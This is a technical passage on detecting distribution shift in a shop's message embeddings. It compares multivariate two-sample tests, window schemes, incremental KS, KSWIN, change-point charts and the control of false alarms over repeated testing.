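The obvious way to generalise the KS and CvM tests is to extend the empirical distribution function to vectors, with F(x) as the fraction of the sample at or below x in every coordinate. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) describes tests of this kind that check the gap between the two samples' functions only at the data points. This can work with a few coordinates. With 768 independent ones, the probability that one message lies below another in all of them is $2^{-768}$, so both functions would be practically zero at every data point.

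The kernel test, MMD, compares whole vectors through their similarities. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2},$$

where the bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Under the median heuristic, γ is the median distance between pairs of inputs. The test can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, including a change in correlation, and rotating the axes doesn't affect it.

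The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test loses power as dimensions are added because the distances between inputs become nearly equal. For example, with 768 independent coordinates of unit variance, two random inputs are about 39 apart, and this distance varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. A unit shift in the mean raises the average squared distance between a reference input and a new one from 1,536 to 1,537. With the median heuristic, the squared MMD is then about 0.0005, compared with 0.16 for a unit shift in one dimension.

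In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) disputed the belief that kernel tests do not lose power in high dimensions. The belief came partly from a theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of coordinates. But a small error doesn't help if MMD itself has become tiny. The belief also came from simulations that made the problem easier as dimensions were added. If the mean shifts by 1 in every coordinate, for example, each added coordinate makes the two distributions easier to distinguish, which hides the loss of power. Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, constant as dimensions are added. In their example with normal distributions, it stays constant if the mean shifts in only one coordinate.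 Under this rule, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

Tests that don't use kernels lose power too. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that when two distributions differ only in their means, the Gaussian kernel test has the same power in high dimensions as tests designed for means. This holds for large samples under certain conditions, including a bandwidth at least as large as the median heuristic's. If all coordinates are independent with equal variance, no test can do better without knowing more about the shift. So the kernel test also needs about 130 inputs per sample to detect the unit shift, and its ability to detect other changes does not increase that number.

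That ability can be very weak. Suppose the only change is that two of the 768 coordinates acquire a correlation of 0.9. The squared MMD is about 0.0000005, a thousandth of its value for the unit shift, and the test needs roughly 120,000 inputs per sample. KS tests on the sum and difference of every pair need 270. This is an extreme case, because a real shift would probably alter many correlations at once. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a similar failure in a related test of whether two vectors are independent. In high dimensions, that test has no useful power when the coordinates are dependent but uncorrelated.

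The exact kernel test also needs a lot of computation and memory. For the shop's 13,000 messages, it needs a table of 169 million similarities, or about 680 megabytes. The program can reuse the table for every random shuffle, but the table's size grows with the square of the number of messages. Ramdas and colleagues analysed versions that use fewer pairs, and found that each cut in computation also reduces power.

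Pullu and colleagues used random Fourier features, an approximation that avoids the table. The program draws several hundred random directions w, each with a random offset b, and computes cos(w·x + b) for each input x. Products of these cosines, averaged over the random draws, approximate the Gaussian kernel, so the squared distance between the two samples' average cosine values approximates the squared MMD. With 500 features, the shop computes 6.5 million cosines instead of similarities for 84.5 million distinct pairs, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of messages. In the image experiments, Pullu and colleagues found detection rates comparable to those of the exact test, and the false-alarm rate in 60 comparisons without a shift was consistent with 5%.

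### Averaging or searching over directions

KS and CvM tests also become multivariate when applied along every direction in the space, not just the coordinate axes. *Refereeing the Referees* introduces a sliced KS test, which computes the KS statistic along many directions to make the test more sensitive to correlations.

Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging*, averaged the CvM distance over all directions exactly. Their distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it does not depend on the axes. The average over infinitely many directions reduces to a formula about angles. Take two reference inputs $X_1, X_2$ and two new ones $Y_1, Y_2$. Then

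$$W^2 = \frac13 - \frac{1}{2\pi}E\bigl[\angle(X_1-Y_1,\,X_2-Y_1)\bigr] - \frac{1}{2\pi}E\bigl[\angle(Y_1-X_1,\,Y_2-X_1)\bigr].$$

The first angle is at $Y_1$ in the triangle formed by $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y_1$. If all three points come from one distribution, the three corners are interchangeable, so each angle averages 60 degrees, or π/3. Both terms then equal 1/6 and the distance is zero. If the new inputs lie far from the reference inputs, two reference inputs lie in nearly the same direction from a new one, so the angle is small and W² is large.

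The test doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, and a few extreme values can't dominate it, because it uses angles, which don't depend on how far away a point is. Kim and colleagues show that the energy test, a close relative of the kernel test based on plain distances, can lose all its power when outliers contaminate the data, while their test keeps good power. But the statistic is no longer distribution-free, so the program has to shuffle the samples to get a p-value. Computing the formula directly for the shop's messages also involves about 195 billion angles. The team could use a subset of messages or a limited number of random directions, but the result would be less accurate.

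The Radon-Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, from *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks* (2023), uses the direction along which the two samples differ most instead of averaging over directions. *Two-Sample Testing with a Graph-Based Total Variation Integral Probability Metric* (2024) explains that the statistic, in its simplest form, is the largest difference between the fractions of the two samples on one side of any flat boundary. This equals the largest KS distance along any direction. Other versions replace the boundary with a smoother function of a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is also what a single neuron computes.

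This searching makes the test adaptable but also lets it find differences in noise. With 768 coordinates, a flat boundary can perfectly separate any two groups that together contain at most 769 points, unless the points are in some special arrangement. The simplest version then gives a value of 1 for the real samples and for every random shuffle, so it has no power. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. The program must also repeat its search for each shuffle, and a team may want a thousand shuffles.

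### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour test pools the two samples, finds each message's nearest neighbour and counts how often the two come from the same sample. The samples are thoroughly mixed if nothing has changed, but if the new messages occupy a different region, their nearest neighbours will mostly be other new messages.

In high dimensions, a test that counts how many inputs have a nearest neighbour from their own sample can fail to detect a shift. Suppose the two samples are the same size and the new inputs are more spread out around the same centre. With enough coordinates, distances are smallest between two reference inputs, larger between a reference input and a new one, and largest between two new inputs. Almost every input's nearest neighbour is then a reference input. Almost all the reference inputs match their neighbours and almost none of the new ones do, so about half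 of the inputs match, just as they would with no shift.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) avoids this cancellation by counting only the reference inputs. If nothing has changed, about 7,692 of the shop's 10,000 reference messages should have another reference message as their nearest neighbour, and a much larger number raises an alarm. The paper compares tests on simulated, normally distributed data in 2 to 2,500 dimensions, with 250 inputs per sample. When the spread increased, the *ASK-NN* test had the most power across the whole range of dimensions, followed by the kernel test, and the symmetric count lost almost all its power. When the mean shifted, the kernel test and a classical test of means did best.

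They did not simulate a decrease in spread. If the spread decreased, the nearest neighbours of reference inputs would mostly be new inputs, the count would fall, and a test that reacts only to high counts would miss the shift. A team could fix this by also raising an alarm for unusually low counts.

On embeddings of real text, some written by people and some by GPT-4, calculating the test's p-values with the formula did not keep the false-alarm rate at its stated level, but shuffling did. A nearest-neighbour search still compares many pairs but does not have to store all the similarities, and in the reported timings it handled larger samples than the kernel test before running out of memory. Counting only reference inputs saves the most work when the reference sample is the smaller one. For the shop, it would save less than a quarter of the work.

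### Classifiers

A classifier trained to distinguish reference messages from new ones can combine coordinates and learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates. But it can detect only the kinds of difference it can learn, and the team has to choose the classifier before knowing what will change.

Hinder and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, beat a random forest on the dataset where the square moved, but it was no better than guessing on the two datasets where only the relationship between coordinates changed. A random forest did well on the overlapping squares but had trouble with the correlated normal data, since its decision trees split one coordinate at a time. A nearest-neighbour classifier was clearly the best on the normal data and the worst on the moving square. Performance also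 declined quickly as they added noise coordinates, even for forests, which are supposed to select useful features.

The method requires training every evening, which leaves fewer messages for the test. Cross-validation, which trains several classifiers and tests each on a different part of the data, uses the messages more fully but multiplies the training time. In Asadi's comparison, logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation scored between 0.88 and 0.99 when 10% of a window was anomalous.

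### When few inputs have changed

A shift that affects only a few messages is hard to detect even when a test uses all the coordinates. When Asadi reduced the anomalies to ten of the 500 inputs in a window (2%), the average score fell to 0.60 for both the kernel test and the classifier, and to 0.57 for KS distances along principal components. The sliced Wasserstein distance did somewhat better, at 0.73.

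Wang, Xu and Tang (2024), in *Half-KFN*, also found ordinary nearest-neighbour tests unsatisfactory when few inputs have changed. Their test uses farthest neighbours instead, measured on a classifier's softmax outputs. Altered inputs often get less confident predictions, so their outputs are far from those of normal inputs with the same predicted category. For each reference input, the test finds the most distant inputs in its predicted category and counts how many are new. They report better sensitivity than conventional tests, but the method relies on altered inputs having unusual outputs.

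Asadi's own detector scored 0.86 with 2% anomalies. It describes the reference data as a set of clusters and measures the fraction of new inputs that lie outside all of them. High dimension causes trouble here too, because a normal input in d dimensions typically lies about √d standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. With 36 or 64 coordinates, a conventional limit of three standard deviations therefore classifies almost every input as an outlier. At that limit, the detector scored exactly 0.50 on both datasets with that many coordinates. Adjusting the limit to the number of coordinates raised the scores to 1.00 and 0.89 when 10% of the window was anomalous.

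The detector counts unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot detect a change in the proportions of familiar ones. Asadi resampled normal inputs to make some clusters more common, and the detector scored no better than chance on the three datasets where the inputs clearly stayed within known clusters. The kernel test scored at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The courier's strike brings in more delivery messages of a familiar kind, so to detect it the shop would need the kernel test or another comparison of whole distributions.

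## Sudden and gradual shifts under different choices of window

A stream is a single sequence of inputs, so the team has to decide how to divide it into the two samples that the test compares. A poor choice can hide a shift that the KS and CvM tests would otherwise detect easily.

### Three ways to divide a stream

With a fixed reference, the program compares the most recent inputs with an unchanging stored sample, as the shop does with its March messages. With adjacent windows, it compares the most recent inputs with the ones just before them, and both windows move forward as inputs arrive. With a scan, it keeps all inputs since monitoring began, splits them at every possible point and looks for the split where the two sides differ most.

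The examples below use a KS test with 500 inputs in each sample, which is about four hours of the shop's messages. At the 0.05 level, the threshold is 1.358√(2/500) = 0.086. The inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each calculation finds when the true distance between the two windows reaches the threshold. A real alarm can come earlier or later by chance.

### A sudden shift

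If the mean suddenly rises by one standard deviation, the KS distance between the old and new distributions is 0.383. When k of the 500 inputs in the current window are new, the window's distance from a fixed reference is 0.383 × k/500, which reaches 0.086 at k = 112. The distance keeps rising until the window contains only new inputs, and then stays at 0.383 until the team replaces the reference.

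With adjacent windows, the distance also crosses the threshold after 112 new inputs and peaks at 0.383 after 500. New inputs then start to fill the older window, so the distance falls below the threshold after 888 inputs and reaches zero after 1,000, when both windows contain only new inputs. A test run only once a day could miss the shift completely, because 888 messages arrive in about seven hours.

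For windows of w inputs, the threshold is 1.92/√w, so the number of new inputs needed for this shift is

$$k = \frac{1.92}{0.383}\sqrt{w} \approx 5\sqrt{w}.$$

With a smaller window, the test therefore detects a large sudden shift sooner, down to a window of about 25 inputs, all of which must be new. A larger reference sample also speeds up detection. With 10,000 reference messages and a window of 500, the threshold falls to 0.062, and 81 new inputs are enough.

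### A slow movement

Now suppose the mean rises by 0.0001 standard deviations with every input. For the shop, this is 0.3 standard deviations a day, or about two a week. The centres of two adjacent windows of 500 are 500 inputs apart, so their means differ by 0.05 standard deviations and their KS distance is 0.02. The distance stays far below the threshold of 0.086 for as long as the mean keeps rising at this rate. Even a t-test would have only about 12% power on windows of this size.

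With a fixed reference, the difference builds up. The distance reaches the threshold when the average of the current window has moved by 0.216 standard deviations. The stream drifts that far in 2,158 inputs, but the middle of the window is 250 inputs behind the newest one, so the distance crosses the threshold after about 2,400 inputs.

Larger adjacent windows can detect the movement too. If the mean moves by v standard deviations per input, two windows of w inputs have means that differ by vw. For small differences, the KS distance is about 0.399 times this. Dividing by the threshold gives

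$$\frac{0.399\,vw}{1.92/\sqrt{w}} \approx 0.208\,v\,w^{3/2}.$$

Doubling the window size doubles the distance between the windows and lowers the threshold by a factor of √2, so the ratio of distance to threshold rises by a factor of 2.8. The ratio reaches 1 at w = (4.81/v)^(2/3), which is about 1,300 inputs per window for this example. If the movement were ten times slower, the windows would have to be 4.6 times as large, or about 6,100 inputs each.

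Adjacent windows of a suitable size can be as fast as a fixed reference. With 2,000 inputs in each, they would cross the threshold after about 2,100 inputs. But the team would need to know roughly how fast the movement is to choose that size, whereas a fixed reference reveals movement at any speed if it continues long enough.

### A growing share of new inputs

In a mixing shift where the new source's mean is one standard deviation higher and its share rises steadily from zero to one over L inputs, the distance between two windows is 0.383 times the difference between the new source's average share in each. The distance reaches the threshold of 0.086 when those shares differ by 22 percentage points, so adjacent windows of 500 inputs cross it only if L is less than about 2,200.

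The same 3/2 power applies because the difference in shares is w/L. The table compares the schemes, and its last column gives the smallest equal adjacent windows that would cross the threshold.

| Shift | Inputs until a fixed reference crosses | Largest distance between adjacent windows of 500 | Adjacent windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, one standard deviation | 112 | 0.383 | 25 |
| Moving, 0.0001 per input | 2,400 | 0.020 | 1,300 |
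| Moving, 0.00001 per input | 21,800 | 0.002 | 6,100 |
| Mixing over 5,000 inputs | 1,400 | 0.038 | 860 |
| Mixing over 20,000 inputs | 4,700 | 0.010 | 2,200 |

The shop's expansion into a second country is a much slower mixing shift, with a duration of 20 days. If the new customers' messages have values one standard deviation higher, comparing each day with the day before never detects the change. Even at the midpoint, when the new customers' share grows fastest, it rises by only 5 percentage points a day, which gives a distance of 0.019, below the threshold of 0.035. The distance from the March messages crosses the threshold 12 days before the midpoint, when about 8% of messages come from the new country.

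These delays are similar for mixing and moving shifts when the old and new distributions are only one standard deviation apart, but they differ more when the distributions are far apart. If the means differ by four standard deviations, the KS distance from the reference a tenth of the way through the change is 0.095 for a mixing shift and 0.159 for a moving one. At that point, nine-tenths of the inputs in the mixing shift still come from the old distribution, while every input in the moving shift comes from a slightly different one.

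### Recurring cycles

Suppose the shop's weekend messages always have values one standard deviation higher than its weekday messages. If the reference sample covers one full week, two-sevenths of it comes from the weekend. The distance from the reference sample is then 2/7 × 0.383 = 0.109 for a weekday window and 0.274 for a weekend window. Both are far above the threshold of 0.027 for samples of 3,000 and 21,000, so the shop gets an alarm every evening although nothing unusual has happened.

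A seven-day window solves this because any seven consecutive days contain five weekdays and two weekend days, the same mixture as the reference. The length has to match the cycle exactly. An eight-day window contains either two or three weekend days, and both mixtures differ from the reference enough to cross the threshold. Comparing two adjacent seven-day windows also cancels the cycle.

The larger window delays detection of other changes. The test would need about 800 new messages, or six and a half hours' worth, to detect a sudden shift of one standard deviation on all days. Using separate references for weekdays and weekends avoids this delay, but the team has to know about the cycle in advance.

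### The incremental KS test

A program that tests after every input repeats nearly the same calculation each time, because only one value has entered the window and one has left. *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, by dos Reis, Flach and colleagues (2016), introduced a way to update the KS distance instead of recalculating it.

For samples of equal size, the program stores a count beside each value in the pooled, sorted list: the number of reference values at or below that point minus the number of current values at or below it. The KS distance is the largest absolute count divided by the size of one sample. In the earlier worked example, the reference values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and the current values are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. The counts are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so D = 3/5. If 0.8 leaves the window and 1.4 enters,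 the removal adds one to every count to the right of 0.8, and the insertion subtracts one from every count at or to the right of 1.4. The count at 0.9 becomes 4, so D rises to 4/5.

Changing every count to the right one by one would be slow, so the program keeps the values in a binary search tree. Each node records the largest and smallest count beneath it and any amount the program still has to add to all the counts there. An update affects only the nodes along a few paths through the tree, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the sample size. The program can read D from the top of the tree. When the samples differ in size, the program gives each value in the smaller sample more weight, in proportion to the ratio of the sizes, which has to stay constant.

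On a stream of 10,000 values with windows of 1,000, the incremental version took 0.04 seconds and the ordinary version 5.3 seconds. At those speeds, testing all 768 coordinates after each of the shop's 3,000 daily messages would take about nine seconds a day instead of 20 minutes. Both versions give the same test results, so the faster one doesn't increase statistical power.

### A comparison of fixed and moving references

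Dos Reis and colleagues used a fixed reference, the classifier's own training data, because they wanted to know whether the classifier was out of date. After an alarm, the program requested correct labels for the current window, retrained the classifier and made that window the new reference. They compared this with a method by Žliobaitė that uses adjacent windows.

Both methods monitored a naive Bayes classifier's output probabilities on six datasets. With the fixed reference, the classifier averaged 91% of the accuracy of one that retrained continually, compared with 82% with adjacent windows. The fixed reference also led to more retraining and used labels for 26% of inputs instead of 16%, so some of the gain came from extra labels.

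Adjacent windows and a fixed reference differed most clearly on a stream of 1,600 records of five people repeatedly typing the same password. Dos Reis and colleagues expected gradual change, because people may type faster with practice. Adjacent windows of 100 records never raised an alarm, and accuracy was 48%, the same as for a classifier that was never updated. Accuracy with a fixed reference was 72%. But on spoken digits that alternated between male and female speakers, adjacent windows raised one alarm and the fixed reference raised none, although neither method was accurate.

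Replacing the reference immediately after an alarm can lead to another alarm, because the new reference may still contain mostly old data. After the sudden shift of one standard deviation, a window of 500 crosses the threshold with only 112 new inputs. The other 78% of the window is old data, so if the program adopts it as the reference, later windows will soon cause another alarm. Dos Reis and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001 partly to avoid alarms while a window still mixes old and new data. At that stricter level, 72% of a window of 100 has to be new before this shift crosses the threshold, but only 32% of a window of 500. Waiting after an alarm until the window contains only new data, and then adopting it as the reference, is more reliable.

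### KSWIN

Kolmogorov-Smirnov Windowing, or KSWIN, is a version of the adjacent-window scheme that needs little memory. Raab, Heusinger and Schleif introduced it in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020). The Python library page scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* gives the algorithm:

1. Keep the last 100 values of the stream.
2. Take the most recent 30 as the current sample.
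3. Draw 30 values at random from the other 70 as the reference.
4. Compute the KS distance between the two samples of 30.
5. Report drift if the distance exceeds √(−ln α / 30), where α is 0.005 by default.
6. When a new value arrives, drop the oldest and repeat.

KSWIN's documented default threshold is 0.42. At the stated level of 0.005, the usual formula for two samples of 30 gives 0.447, because it uses ln(α/2) where KSWIN uses ln α. The usual formula gives 0.42 at a level of 0.01. Since D can only be a multiple of 1/30, the exact probability of a false alarm in a single test is 0.0065, slightly above the stated 0.005.

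With such small samples, KSWIN is suitable only for large, sudden shifts. The shift of one standard deviation has a distance of 0.383, which is below the threshold even when all 30 recent values come from after the change, although chance may still produce an alarm. The older part of the window also fills with values from after the change, and the signal disappears after 100 inputs. The centres of the two parts are only 50 inputs apart, so a gradual shift would have to move the mean by more than 0.02 standard deviations per input, 200 times the speed in the earlier example, to create a large enough difference.

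Drawing 30 of the 70 older values makes the samples equal in size but wastes data. Using all 70 would lower the threshold by about 15% at the same significance level. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same stream can also raise alarms at different times.

*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* points out that a detector can miss recurring shifts. If it happens to sample a cycle at matching intervals, both samples can come from the same phase, and the test finds no difference even though the distribution keeps changing. This would help a team that wants to ignore ordinary cycles if it happened reliably.

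### Change-point charts

After a sudden shift, a fixed-size window usually contains a mixture of old and new inputs. In the example, 112 new inputs are needed because the 388 old ones in the window dilute them. Comparing only the new inputs with a large sample of old ones would require about 13 new inputs at the same single-test threshold. A scan can make this comparison because one of its splits falls exactly at the change.

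Ross and Adams (2012) built two such charts, one from the KS test and one from the CvM test, and designed them to detect any change in the distribution of a single number. Ross (2015), in *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R*, describes the procedure and the accompanying software. After each new input $x_t$, the program does the following:

1. For every split k from 2 to t − 1, it computes the two-sample statistic for $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and $x_{k+1}, \dots, x_t$.
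2. It standardises each statistic, using the mean and standard deviation that the statistic has at that split when nothing has changed.
3. It takes the largest standardised value, $W_t$.
4. If $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h_t$, it raises an alarm and reports the split with the largest value as the estimated time of the change.
5. After an alarm, it restarts with the inputs that follow.

Standardising makes the CvM statistic T comparable across splits. When nothing has changed, T has the same average at every split, but its standard deviation is only about half as large near either end as in the middle. Without standardising, the maximum would come from the middle too often.

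Because the program takes the maximum over many splits, $h_t$ has to be higher than the threshold for a single test. Ross's software contains thresholds from simulations, and one set of simulations is enough because both tests are distribution-free. The thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm constant at each step, which fixes the average run length.

Li (2017), in *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes*, simulated the CvM chart, which Ross and Adams had recommended over the KS chart because it usually performs better. The table gives the average number of inputs between a sudden change in normal data and the alarm. It also includes a similar chart based on the Lepage test, which combines tests for location and spread.

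| Change | CvM, after 50 old inputs | CvM, after 300 | Lepage, after 50 | Lepage, after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.25 standard deviations | 383 | 164 | 437 | 228 |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 158 | 38 | 232 | 50 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 15 | 11 | 20 | 12 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 202 | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Standard deviation halves | 563 | 103 | 62 | 31 |

The CvM chart is slightly faster for changes in the mean and much slower for changes in spread, as the weakness of the CvM test would suggest. The number of old inputs also matters a great deal, especially for small changes. By a rough calculation, the KS test's threshold with 50 old inputs can't fall below 1.358/√50 = 0.192, however many new inputs arrive, while a rise of 0.25 standard deviations in the mean produces a distance of only 0.10. With 300 old inputs the limit is 0.078, so the same rise can cross it. Restarting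 a chart after every alarm therefore makes small shifts hard to detect until enough old inputs accumulate again.

A gradual shift has no clean split between old and new inputs. Suppose the mean starts to rise by 0.0001 standard deviations per input after 500 normal inputs. With the threshold for a single KS test, the best split would first trigger an alarm about 2,300 inputs into the rise, close to the 2,400 for a fixed reference. That split is about 970 inputs into the rise, so the scan would date the change well after its real start. A scan also needs a higher threshold than a single test, which would delay the alarm further. But unlike adjacent windows of 500, a scan can still detect the shift, because it also compares long stretches of the history.

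Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020), in *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*, combine a scan with a reference sample. They treat the first m inputs as normal and consider only later splits. A common form of the KS scan, after k inputs, is

$$\sqrt{k}\;\max_{j<k}\; p\,(1-p)\,D_j, \qquad p = j/k,$$

where $D_j$ is the KS distance between the first j inputs and the rest, and p is the fraction of inputs before the split. This weighting favours changes in the middle of the history. Compared with a statistic that treats all splits equally, it multiplies each one by √(p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.5 in the middle, but only 0.1 for a change 100 inputs ago in a history of 10,000. Kojadinovic and Verdier offer a different weighting that largely removes the imbalance and can therefore speed up the detection of recent changes. For streams where neighbouring inputs depend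 on one another, they estimate the thresholds by a form of resampling that preserves the dependence.

A simpler scheme compares the reference with everything received since monitoring began. This avoids a scan, but earlier normal inputs heavily dilute a late change. With 10,000 reference messages and 10,000 normal messages received since monitoring began, a sudden shift of one standard deviation would cross the threshold after about 520 new messages, compared with 81 for a moving window of 500.

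Li describes scans as computationally intensive because the program must consider every split after every input. Ross notes that the program can usually update the statistics from the previous step without much extra work. The history still grows until an alarm, which can take a long time to come in a stable stream.

### Step and linear drift in image embeddings

An early experiment by Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, compared repeated tests on adjacent windows with the CvM change-point chart. They fed images to a neural network in batches of 16 and reduced each batch to one number, the distance between its average embedding and the average for the training images. They used two measures of distance, cosine distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence.

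Each of 15 streams contained 120 batches and changed from one kind of image to another, such as from animals to plants. In the step version, all images from batch 60 onwards were of the new kind. The linear version was a mixing shift, in which the share of new images rose steadily and reached 100% at batch 80. After every batch, the detector with adjacent windows compared the latest 20 batches with the 20 before them, using a Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level. This test is sensitive mainly to changes in location.

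The table gives the average delay in batches, counting the first batch with new images as one.

| Detector | Distance measure | Step | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Mann-Whitney tests | Kullback-Leibler | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Repeated Mann-Whitney tests | Cosine | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| CvM chart | Kullback-Leibler | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| CvM chart | Cosine | 7.0 | 18.1 |

Both methods detected every change. The chart took about seven batches to detect a step change. For linear drift, its average delay was close to the full length of the transition, and by then about nine in ten incoming images were of the new kind.

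The repeated tests were faster but raised many false alarms, while the chart raised none. In the step streams, the repeated tests raised 43 false alarms with one distance measure and 37 with the other, each out of 300 tests before the change. A 5% rate would give about 15. False alarms from overlapping windows tend to cluster, so these counts are unreliable estimates of the false alarm rate. The chart's lack of false alarms is also limited evidence, because each stream had only 59 batches before the change.

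Some of the speed of the repeated tests was probably luck. In the linear stream that changed from plants to fungi, they raised an alarm in the first batch of the drift with both distance measures. On average, fewer than one of the 16 images in that batch was new, so the alarm can hardly have been a response to the change, but the scoring counted it as a correct detection with the shortest possible delay. Ackerman and colleagues also scored the methods with a penalty for both delays and false alarms. On that score, the repeated tests did better only when the penalty for false alarms was very small.

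### How benchmarks measure delay

Two benchmarks from 2026 define a correct detection more carefully, but in different ways. Cerqueira and colleagues accept any alarm from the start of a drift until a maximum delay after its end. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, measure the maximum delay from the start of the drift. Suppose a gradual drift lasts 2,000 inputs, the maximum delay is 500, and a detector raises an alarm 1,500 inputs after the drift starts. The first rule would count this as a correct detection, while the second would count it as a false alarm and the drift as missed.

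Cerqueira and colleagues also divide the delay by the maximum delay so that they can compare datasets. They describe the result as a number between 0 and 1, but it can be larger because they measure the delay from the start of the drift. In the example, it would be 1,500/500 = 3. For gradual drifts, the normalised delay therefore depends partly on how long the experimenters made the transition.

An average delay also leaves out the drifts that a detector misses. In one gradual stream, Iovine and colleagues ran a detector called DDM, which monitors a classifier's error rate, with three classifiers. Its average delay was 2,689 inputs with naive Bayes, 711 with a decision tree and 358 with an adaptive tree. DDM missed 80% of the drifts with the adaptive tree, where its delay was shortest, compared with 40% with the decision tree. The delay depends on the classifier because DDM responds only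 to errors, and an adaptive classifier may recover before its errors accumulate.

A fixed reference also causes repeated alarms, because after a lasting shift every test raises one until the team replaces the reference. Iovine and colleagues count the first alarm within the allowed period as a detection and ignore the rest in that period. They count any later alarms as false, even though the inputs still differ from the reference. A benchmark therefore has to specify what the detector does after an alarm as well as how it decides to raise one.

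Both benchmarks found gradual drifts harder to detect than sudden ones. Neither included the KS test, the CvM test or KSWIN, and nearly all the detectors monitored a classifier's errors, which requires labels. In Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, the detector ABCD(X) monitored the inputs directly. When the features swapped places, its average rank among 14 detectors was 1.0 for sudden drifts and 3.3 for gradual ones.

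ABCD(X) did badly when the experimenters removed every input whose value for one randomly chosen feature was above the median, with average ranks of 12.7 for sudden drifts and 13.0 for gradual ones. For a continuous feature, this change produces a KS distance of 0.5, and by the rough guide to sample size, a KS test on that feature would need only about 15 inputs per sample. The ranks of these detectors are therefore poor evidence of how per-coordinate tests would perform. The benchmark also has no recurring shifts, because Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset before adding a drift, which removed any seasonality.

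## False alarms when a test is repeated over time

A significance level of 0.05 limits the false-alarm rate of a single test to 5%. But a monitor repeats the test every day, or after every input, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm.

If the shop tests one coordinate every evening at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 evenings is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. If it tests fourteen independent features each day without correction, at least one raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% of days. A Bonferroni correction across the features brings the daily rate back to 5%, but the probability of a false alarm within 30 days is still 79%.

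The tests in a real monitor are seldom independent, and the effect on the error rate depends on what they share.

### Testing a growing sample

To gain power, the shop might pool all the messages received since monitoring began and test the pool every evening. The usual threshold accounts for the size of the pool but not for the number of times the program tests it.

The same problem arises in clinical trials when data are tested repeatedly as they accumulate. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten such tests at the 5% level give a false positive in nearly 20% of trials (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Ten independent tests would give 40%, but the rate is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data, so the errors tend to coincide. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings the overall rate back to 5%, whereas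 a Bonferroni correction would set the level at 0.5%.

Testing more often raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the tested attribute had no effect, and ran a test at the 5% significance level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of 1,000 simulations, at least one test gave a false alarm.

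With no limit on the sample size, the error rate can reach 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from the truth. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, use it to prove that error limits for the median are certain to fail at some point if, after t inputs, they stay narrower than about

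$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln t}{2t}}.$$

When the program compares a growing sample with a known distribution, the KS threshold at the 0.05 level is 1.358/√t. This becomes narrower than the iterated-logarithm bound only when t passes e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ inputs. The shop would need about 200 billion years to receive that many messages. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's remark that the iterated logarithm "increases with fabulous slowness". The practical problem is the 20% or 35% chance of a false alarm, which is reached early.

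With a fixed reference sample, the probability of a false alarm levels off below 100%. As the pool of new messages grows, its distance from the March reference sample settles at that sample's own random error. In about 5% of possible reference samples, this error is above the threshold, and the false alarm becomes permanent.

### Overlapping windows

Suppose the shop tests a seven-day window every evening. Consecutive windows share six days of messages, so their results usually agree. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the shop still expects about 18 false alarms a year, but they often fall on consecutive evenings. For a test that compares averages with a very large reference sample, a false alarm is followed by another the next evening about half the time, so the 18 false alarms form only about nine separate runs.

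Overlap therefore lowers the rate at which new false alarms begin. In this example, after an evening with no alarm, the chance of a false alarm the next evening is about 2.5% instead of 5%. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes the same effect for windows that move forward one input at a time. If the team sets the threshold for the first full window and never changes it, the later false-alarm rate is lower than intended, by an unknown amount, and real shifts take longer to detect. In one earlier detector, this effect and a second bias together made the average time to a false alarm orders of magnitude longer than specified.

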